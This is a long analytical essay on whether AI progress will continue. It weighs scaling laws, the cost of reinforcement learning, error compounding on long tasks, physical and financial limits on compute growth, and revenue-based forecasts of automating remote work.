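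In the experiment, more reinforcement learning did little to raise larger models' chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right. Some got slightly worse, and further pretraining could be a better use of the compute. A model might still have become more reliable on its first attempt, which this measure would miss. A model with 20 million parameters is also tiny by commercial standards. Still, the results suggest that later training cannot fully replace pretraining, and that pretraining may require most of the compute needed to overcome some remaining barriers.

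### Do abilities rise together?

If all abilities depended on one underlying ability, any breakthrough that raised it would help with every remaining barrier. Benchmark scores seem to support this, since models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.68 for pairs of benchmarks from different categories, such as math and coding, not much lower than the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

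Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the common factor directly, using principal component analysis. The method gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores, choosing the weights so that the total captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

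The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores high on it tends to be good at science questions, programming, computer-aided design and mathematics. Many models lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may make this component look somewhat stronger than it is.

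Only one other component stood out, barely, from what random data would produce. Models that score high on it are good at using computers and carrying out office tasks but worse at video and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

Other researchers have found a common factor, though they disagree about whether it is the only one. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks were positively correlated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* describes a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, and a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing. But according to the *ADELE technical blog*, an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found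 three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modeling.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one factor captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, there is a single underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Suppose a company has separate teams for coding, math and vision, and each team raises its own score by ten points a year. The three scores will be perfectly correlated, even though closing the vision team would stop progress only on vision. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so we can't tell from the common factor alone whether the next barrier will be easier.

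Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and other tasks that involve taking actions, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees this as a sign that the companies do not expect models to gain later skills without training on them specifically.

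There is also evidence that training a model on one task can improve its performance on others. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reports that reasoning models became good at working out where a photograph was taken without being explicitly trained to. Pretraining is a better example, because learning to predict ordinary web text improved performance on many language tasks that had previously needed specialized models.

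The common factor also describes only the abilities people have chosen to test, and only the differences between models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI systems, which makes it hard to place people and AI systems on a single scale of difficulty. A model can therefore move far up the scale without getting closer to people on a particular weakness, such as continual learning.

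Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that could not have been in their training data, and checking whether the scores still follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain. The fan-made Pokémon games that Ashok and colleagues used come fairly close to such a test, and their agent failed at them, which suggests little transfer. They tested only one agent this way, so stronger models may do better.

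### When does a breakthrough lower the next barrier?

A breakthrough most clearly makes the next one easier when the resulting system sometimes succeeds at the new task and researchers can recognize the successes. Reasoning met both conditions before o1. With chain-of-thought prompting, models could already work through some problems, and a computer could check their answers to math and coding questions. Freelance projects now partly meet the conditions, because AI systems complete some of them to a client's standard, but a person has to judge the results.

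In other cases, a breakthrough mostly reveals the next barrier. Lack of lasting memory hardly mattered in a chess program, but it became a serious obstacle once language models were good enough for people to want them as coworkers. Revealing the barrier is some progress, because researchers can now test solutions on real systems, but a solution may still be hard to find.

So far, models show little sign of a capacity for continual learning that further training could bring out. Practice barely helped the mid-sized model that Ashok and colleagues tested. If a stronger model clearly improved with practice in an unfamiliar game, that would be a good reason to expect this barrier to fall as easily as the barrier to reasoning did.

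## How much more does each further gain cost in computation?

Even if more training would break a remaining barrier, a company has to be able to afford it. Since 2020, researchers have estimated the effect of more training with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Optimists point to how regularly models improve under these formulas, while pessimists point to how much more compute each improvement takes than the last.

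### The two main formulas

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of q, its loss on that token is −ln(q), and researchers average this over many tokens. A model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 400 at a loss of 6 and about 1 in 20 at a loss of 3.

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They fitted three formulas for the loss, L:

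- L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words.
- L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- L = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

The first two apply when only the model's size or only the amount of data limits performance. The third assumes that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data.

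All three are power laws, so multiplying the input by a given factor always divides the loss by the same amount. Doubling the compute divides the loss by 2^0.05, which cuts it by just over 3%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute, because (2^20)^0.05 = 2.

Two years later, DeepMind researchers trained over 400 models, most of them larger than Kaplan's. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a single formula:

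L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. No amount of training will let a model reliably predict how a stranger's sentence beginning "My sister's name is" continues. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is for limited training data.

The new formula also changed how companies used their compute. With ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and more than four times as much data. With about the same compute as Gopher, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam questions, over seven percentage points higher.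 Under the formula, its loss is only 0.05 lower, at 1.94 compared with 1.99 for Gopher.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the disagreement to parameters that Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their count, which make up a large share of a small model. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the DeepMind formula and raised the estimated floor to 1.82.

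### Does halving the error take a million times the compute?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people were too impressed by the charts of these laws. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that both axes are logarithmic, which hides how little the loss falls. On OpenAI's chart for compute, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute. If we define accuracy as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a method practical if the compute it requires grows even as fast as the 11th power.

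Ord's arithmetic is correct. The exponent of 20 is 1/0.050, and Kaplan's formula gives losses of 5.95 and 2.98 at the two ends of the chart Ord read. Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given loss but have not changed this relationship, so the next halving still takes a million times more compute. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on an alternative network design, likewise cites studies in which most new techniques lowered the loss without changing the exponent.

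But the figure of a million depends on measuring progress by total loss. The same drop from 6 to 3 halves the loss but makes the correct token about 20 times as probable, a much larger improvement by that measure.

Kaplan's formula also has no floor, so it cannot hold forever, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged. Ord estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The formula predicts a loss of 1.43 for that much computation, which is below the floor Hoffmann and colleagues estimated. The two teams used different text, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the formula was probably close to its limit at that scale.

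Once we include a floor, halving the total loss soon becomes impossible, since a model with a loss of 2 can never reach 1. Only the part above the floor can shrink, but it shrinks faster with added compute than it would under Kaplan's exponent. Pearce and Song give exponents of 0.155 and 0.178, depending on which fit of the DeepMind formula they use, so halving the part above the floor takes between 49 and 88 times as much compute. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, roughly enough for one halving each time.

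In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving the error "that's remaining" takes a million times as much compute. This is right only if the unpredictability of text counts as error. He also argued in *The Scaling Paradox* that the DeepMind results make matters worse, because their curve bends and the loss falls more slowly than a power law would predict. The curve does bend, but the unpredictability of text puts a floor under the loss, which would bend the curve even if the reducible part followed a perfect power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two for one family of six models.

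The range of 49 to 88 is also uncertain, because nobody knows exactly where the floor is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists the choice of floor among the main sources of uncertainty in its extrapolations. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the DeepMind formula fits the original data well but becomes less accurate the further one extrapolates from small training runs to large ones. The formula can describe past increases in compute, but a forecast for another millionfold increase would be little better than a guess.

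### The price of reinforcement learning

Ord made a separate estimate for reinforcement learning in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). He compares two charts that OpenAI released with o1, both of which show the model's scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school students. One chart plots the scores against the compute the model uses to think about each problem, and the other plots them against the amount of reinforcement learning it has had.

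Using a hundred times more computation for thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using a hundred times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate, showing that a 10,000-fold increase across o1 and o3 raised the score on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%.

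Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. He cites estimates that 100 times more pretraining improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more thinking. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking for the same gain, so it would have to grow by a factor of about a million to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This figure is unrelated to the factor of a million in Kaplan's scaling law.

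The first increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started at around 1% of it. In July 2025, the AI company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Another millionfold increase would take a million data centers like the one xAI used. Ord thought there was room for perhaps one more tenfold increase that would add little to the total.

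Part of the explanation is that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, every token of text provides a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, a long attempt may produce only a pass or a fail, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model passes 1% of the time, the average is only 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always a fail. Ord guesses in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that a task at the frontier takes about a million tokens of output. He concludes that reinforcement learning yields roughly a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. But that information can be more useful, because a pass or fail bears directly on whether a model can finish a given task, while most of the information in another page of web text does not.

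Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to use longer thinking well, but doubts Ord's figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. OpenAI also had little reason to economize while reinforcement learning was a small part of its budget. In one set of experiments, performance rose more than twice as steeply with a newer algorithm as with a standard one, though these experiments used far less compute than o1 did. If the slope could be doubled at the frontier, Ord's 10,000 would drop to 100. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the algorithm, it is a weak basis for predicting when progress will stop.

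Epoch AI also points out that once AI has an ability, using it quickly becomes cheaper. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, scoring about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. After allowing for the higher price per token, the cost had fallen by about two-thirds. But we can't infer from this how much the next ability will cost when it first appears.

Since Ord wrote, Cursor has reported further gains from reinforcement learning, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. Both results are consistent with his view, because he expected longer thinking to keep producing gains while using more computation on every task.

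### Small errors and long tasks

Loss measures how well a model predicts each token, but people mostly pay for finished work. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The model then completes a chain of n steps with probability p^n, so the length it completes half the time is n = ln(0.5) / ln(p). The table also gives the length it completes 99% of the time.

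| Chance that each step succeeds | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | Fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps can complete tasks ten times as long, even though its score on a single-step test rises by less than one percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't.

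The researchers tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they gave the model a word, and it had to look up the word's number and add that number to a running total. They used seven models from two families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told the models to answer without thinking first.

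All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted much longer before making a mistake, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. However, with at most four model sizes per family, Sinha and colleagues did not try to fit a scaling law.

A second experiment measured the longest list of words that each model, given all the words at once, could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond about six words. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the steps were independent, the last three models' accuracy on a single step would be about 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%. A one-step test would show almost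 no difference between them, although GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long as Gemini did.

When errors are rare, the length of the chain is inversely proportional to the error rate, so a chain ten times as long requires a tenth of the error rate. But the formula doesn't include how much compute that reduction takes. If the error rate fell only as fast as the reducible part of the loss, doubling the length of a task would take 49 to 88 times as much compute, or about three years of growth at fourfold a year.

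Actual progress has been much faster. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months. Reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better algorithms probably account for much of the difference. Results on real tasks therefore give some support to the argument that small gains add up, but we can't use the scaling laws for loss to calculate how much computation a longer task requires.

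### Where the simple calculation fails

Real errors are often not independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this by inserting wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate with a long, correct record, but the inserted errors still affected them. The researchers suspect that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes. In the family they tested, models that think before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

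Models can also notice and fix their mistakes, so the formula underestimates how often they succeed. If a model errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors in time, only 0.1% of its steps cause the task to fail. It can then complete a chain of 693 steps half the time, instead of 69. Catching and fixing errors is easier in programming, where a failed test reveals the error, than in a negotiation, where a bad offer may be impossible to take back.

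Many tasks have one step that is much harder than the rest. Suppose a project has 100 routine steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, and one difficult decision that the model gets right half the time. The model would complete the project 45% of the time. Perfecting all the routine steps would raise this only to 50%, but getting the decision right 90% of the time would raise it to 81%. If the remaining barriers are mostly hard decisions, such as choosing a research direction, making routine steps more reliable will not help much to overcome them.

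Adding up numbers also has little in common with office work, and a short computer program could do it without errors. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real agents choose among many actions and that several plans may be correct. They consider doing well on the task necessary but not sufficient for long projects. But they found that earlier mistakes led to later ones on more realistic benchmarks too, including one that simulates online shopping.

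### Diminishing returns in what?

People use "diminishing returns" in two senses. Ord uses it to mean that each gain takes more compute than the last, which has been true since the first scaling laws. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, the essayist Gwern uses it for results worse than the known scaling laws predict. A trend with diminishing returns in Ord's sense may therefore be exactly what those laws predict.

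Even in Ord's sense, the answer depends on how capability is measured. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether exponential growth in effective compute produces linear or exponential growth in capabilities. The same system could show both. If every tenfold increase in compute cut the error rate per step tenfold, step accuracy would rise from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, while the length of tasks the system could finish would grow in proportion to compute.

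For a company selling AI, the most useful measure of progress is money. Ord accepts that revenue could grow much faster than technical measures of quality, and even faster than costs. A model that takes ten times as much compute to build is a good investment if it earns twenty times as much. This may be why investors keep paying for improvements that look tiny when measured by loss.

To replace workers without supervision, AI must reliably complete long tasks. In an essay listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord proposes that AI agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. On this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 52 seconds. Someone who needs 99% reliability would therefore find AI much less useful than its 50% time horizon suggests, though the 50% and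 99% horizons would grow at the same rate.

Automating AI research may require less reliability, at least where researchers can check results easily. If an agent has a 10% chance of finding a way to speed up a program, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and a quick test shows which one worked. The relevant measure is therefore compute per success. Extra attempts help much less with judgements that take years to check, because until then nobody can tell which answer to keep.

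None of these units helps much with an ability that existing methods hardly produce, as may be true of continual learning. There is no curve to extrapolate until someone finds a method that works. That method could be far more efficient than today's. Ord points out that people become generally intelligent without reading an internet's worth of text, so better ways of learning must exist. If researchers found one, they could run it immediately in the enormous data centers that companies have built for today's methods.

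## Can the inputs that broke the past barriers keep growing?

Most of the barriers that fell after 2012 fell while AI companies were multiplying their compute. In the 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu tried to estimate how much further compute can grow. Like Erdil, he estimated that AI had gained roughly one major capability for every three orders of magnitude of compute, with games, language and reasoning arriving over the nine or ten orders since AlexNet.

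Besiroglu thought compute could grow by another three or four orders of magnitude before data centers, power plants and chip factories took up a sizable share of world output. At the old rate of three orders of magnitude per capability, that is enough for only one more. He suggested that AI might still need three capabilities for remote work: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images, sound and text together as a person does. If each takes three orders of magnitude, all three would require nine.

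The other two could still come later, but slowly. At fourfold growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes five years. If spending levelled off and only the chips improved, by about 1.5 times a year, the same increase would take 17 years.

### Problems with the count

The result seems to depend on how we divide up capabilities. Of the eight barriers from chess to driverless cars, seven have fallen at least partly since 2012, or one for every 1.4 orders of magnitude of compute. At that rate, three or four more orders of magnitude would be enough for two or three more barriers. But the remaining capabilities should be divided just as finely, and "acting autonomously" could easily become several barriers. The important claim is Besiroglu's judgement that about as much remains to be done as AI has achieved since AlexNet, which he did not derive from the compute figures.

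Better algorithms also increase effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, companies invest 2.5 times as much money, and algorithms need only a third as much compute for the same result. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that the total could be much higher or lower.

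Tenfold growth makes the remaining budget look larger, but better algorithms also contributed to the earlier capabilities. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2012 to 2025, they added about six orders of magnitude to the nine or ten from compute. On that assumption, each capability took about five orders of magnitude of effective compute, and the remaining budget is still enough for only about one more.

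Algorithmic progress matters more once spending levels off. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year while chips improved 1.5 times, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, and the next capability would take about eight years instead of 17. Erdil doubts that algorithms would keep improving that fast. He argues that researchers need large experiments to discover most important software improvements, and that many of these work only at large scale. If he is right, algorithmic progress will slow as compute growth slows.

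The third capability on the list also fits the rule poorly, because the last step to reasoning models took little extra training. Someone applying Besiroglu's rule in early 2024 would have expected that step to need far more compute than it did. A new training method could bring another capability with similarly little extra compute, although reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of training compute.

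There has been little time to test the rule since the interview. At four- or fivefold growth a year, training compute would have grown by about one order of magnitude by late 2026, which by the rule is enough for a third of a capability. AI agents became much better at freelance projects over that period, but nobody can say whether that is a third of the way to autonomy, or more.

### Power, chips and text

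Besiroglu's three or four orders of magnitude came partly from research on physical limits. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 400 times that of Grok 4. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

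The table shows how large a training run each constraint would allow by 2030. Epoch AI counts chips in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in operations | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 20 to 600 |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 40 to 4,000 |
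| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 200 to 10,000 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 120 to 400,000 |
| Processing delays | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 6,000 to 200,000 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s drawing about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, arithmetic with fewer digits to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power required by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama used, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

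No single site is close to that yet. The largest known AI data center, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the power available at one site may not keep the largest runs from growing over the next few years. Companies can also spread a run across several sites if the connections between them are fast enough.

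In 2024 the bottlenecks in AI chip production were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data quickly. Supply has grown quickly since, but more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

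By comparison, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If both rates continue, the largest training run's share of the world's AI compute must double every year, unless the run lasts longer or uses the chips more efficiently. That share still has room to grow. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, including what they used to serve customers.

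Companies need the same chips to serve customers, though. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the number of tokens the world's AI chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. A company that can sell every token it produces has to give up revenue to train a larger model.

Text could also become scarce. The indexed web contained about 500 trillion words of unique text in 2024, and Epoch AI expected it to grow by half by 2030. Under the rule Hoffmann and colleagues proposed, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much data. A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 730 trillion tokens, or 550 trillion words. That is nearly three-quarters of the text expected on the indexed web by 2030, and much of that text is poor training material.

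Developers can train on good text several times, and Epoch AI thinks images, video and audio might triple the supply of data. Genewein and colleagues think models may get past a data shortage fairly smoothly by learning from their own attempts at tasks. Learning this way would help least with tasks that are hard to score.

The last row of the table reflects a limit that more chips cannot remove. A network has to finish one batch of data before it starts the next, and each batch takes a minimum amount of time. Developers can use larger batches, but the benefit shrinks beyond a certain size. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts this "latency wall" at 2 × 10^31 operations, and finds that moving data could start to limit training runs above 2 × 10^28. The lower figure is only 40 times the size of Grok 4's training run, though much larger batches might overcome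 the problem.

### Will the money run out first?

Spending may be a tighter limit than any of these. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* says that capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026. Erdil's wage figures imply world output of a little over $100 trillion a year, so AI investment is close to 1% of it. If investment kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 6% of world output after two years, 16% after three and 39% after four.

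Suppose investment stops growing when it reaches 10% of world output. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, it will get there in about two and a half years, and by then chips will provide nearly three times as much compute per dollar. The world could then add about 28 times as much compute a year as it does now, or roughly one and a half orders of magnitude more. The largest training run could grow by more than that, because it uses only part of the world's compute. But Besiroglu's three or four orders of magnitude still seem too high unless companies concentrate far more of the supply on single runs, or AI makes the world economy much larger.

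Companies have not yet slowed their spending on compute. Anthropic's is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's is growing about threefold a year, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

But this money increasingly comes from lenders and investors. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, although the payments will be spread over several years.

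Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Two months later, the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reported that doubts about debt-funded spending had set off a worldwide fall in AI and technology stocks. Both reports can be right, because a company with plenty of money today may be unable to raise ten times as much in 2029. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects growth to continue until 2030 but counts a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

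### Erdil's revenue argument

If AI companies earned enough, they could pay for further growth themselves. Erdil also uses revenue to forecast when AI will automate all remote work, because he thinks revenue tracks useful work better than benchmark scores do. Americans whose jobs can be done from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year, and the United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy. Erdil multiplies by four to get about $30 trillion worldwide, then lowers this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

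He then asks when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. He chose Nvidia because it publishes its accounts and sells chips to most of the industry. If its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate as before his April 2025 essay, it would reach $20 trillion seven or eight years after the essay.

Erdil expected growth to slow. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by a fairly constant $20 billion every quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach the threshold. He also pointed to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, to $800 billion in 2000. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since. He settled on a path between the two extremes, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

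This assumption matters a great deal. The table shows how long seven doublings take if the first takes one year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50%, as in linear growth | 127 |

The table does not support Erdil's claim that any slowdown would put full automation decades away, so that the exact figure is not essential. With a 10% fall per doubling, the seven doublings take only ten years. The dot-com boom shows that growth can slow sharply, but we can't infer from one example whether to expect a fall of 10% or 30%.

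### What AI companies earned in 2026

Erdil had underestimated AI revenue before. In his recorded 2025 conversation with Barnett, he said that in late 2023 he had expected leading AI companies to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year in revenue in about ten years. Anthropic reached the equivalent of $68 billion a year in less than three. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third. These figures come from its filings with the US securities regulator, but quarterly figures are normally unaudited.

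OpenAI is a private company and does not publish audited quarterly accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) takes its third-quarter figure from one unnamed person. The two companies have also calculated revenue differently, so their combined total of about $27 billion for the quarter is rough. By the growth rates in these reports, that is between five and six times as much as a year earlier.

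That is equivalent to $108 billion a year, about seven and a half doublings short of Erdil's threshold. At the past year's pace, the two companies would reach it in about three years. This differs from his Nvidia calculation, and much of what AI companies earn goes to their chip and cloud suppliers. But it shows that revenue at the leading AI companies grew much faster than one doubling a year.

There are also signs of a slowdown. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. That is a steeper drop than Erdil's 30% per doubling implies, although 47% a quarter still compounds to more than a fourfold increase in a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had not grown for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections.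 A few months of unaudited figures cannot establish a trend, and a shortage of compute may have held back sales.

These companies still depend on investors despite rising revenue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, also citing an unnamed source. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter.

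The threshold is uncertain. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of value in 2025, twice Erdil's figure. Reaching the higher figure takes one more doubling, which adds a year if growth stays constant but 12 years on Erdil's path.

AI could also automate all remote work and still earn far less than $20 trillion. If several companies sell similar systems, competition may push prices far below the wages of the people they replace, and most of the benefit would go to customers. OpenAI has already cut prices aggressively. Besiroglu still treats revenue as evidence about the remaining barriers. He told Patel that $100 billion a year in revenue at OpenAI would hardly change his mind, but $500 billion would.

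Erdil supports his 20-year forecast with a second calculation, based on his claim that AI will at first need at least as much compute as the brains of the workers it replaces. He roughly estimates that all human brains together perform 10^25 operations per second. All of Nvidia's data center chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, or 1/2,500 as many. The gap would close in 2033 if computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, and in 2044 if it grew only 1.5-fold, which is about what better chips alone would provide.

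Both dates depend on his estimate for the brain, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. They also depend on AI using compute about as efficiently as people do.

### Must AGI arrive by 2030 or be much delayed?

Several of these limits could start to matter around 2030. 80,000 Hours (2025) concludes that if AGI has not arrived by then, progress could slow seriously. Companies are now increasing their compute unusually fast, so each year they try a wide range of new scales. Once growth slows, they try a narrower range each year, and researchers can add fewer experiments.

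Suppose, as a rough model, that AGI needs more compute than anyone has used so far, and that the amount is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next four orders of magnitude. If compute grows fourfold a year, it covers 0.6 orders of magnitude annually, so each year adds about 15 percentage points to the chance that AGI has been reached, for a total of about 60% after four years. If growth then slows to 1.5-fold a year, each later year adds only about 4 percentage points.

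But if the compute AGI needs could fall anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude, the chance of reaching it in those four years is only 24%, and most of the probability lies after 2030. So a slowdown around 2030 makes AGI less likely in any given later year, but that doesn't mean AGI will probably arrive before then. That depends on how much compute we think AGI needs, and on whether compute is what is missing. A better method for continual learning, for example, might come from an experiment that companies can already afford.

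The date of the slowdown is also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues think rapid progress might continue until at least the end of the decade, but they consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by then. Higher revenue could delay the financial limit, and 80,000 Hours notes that a recession, a pandemic or a war could bring it forward.

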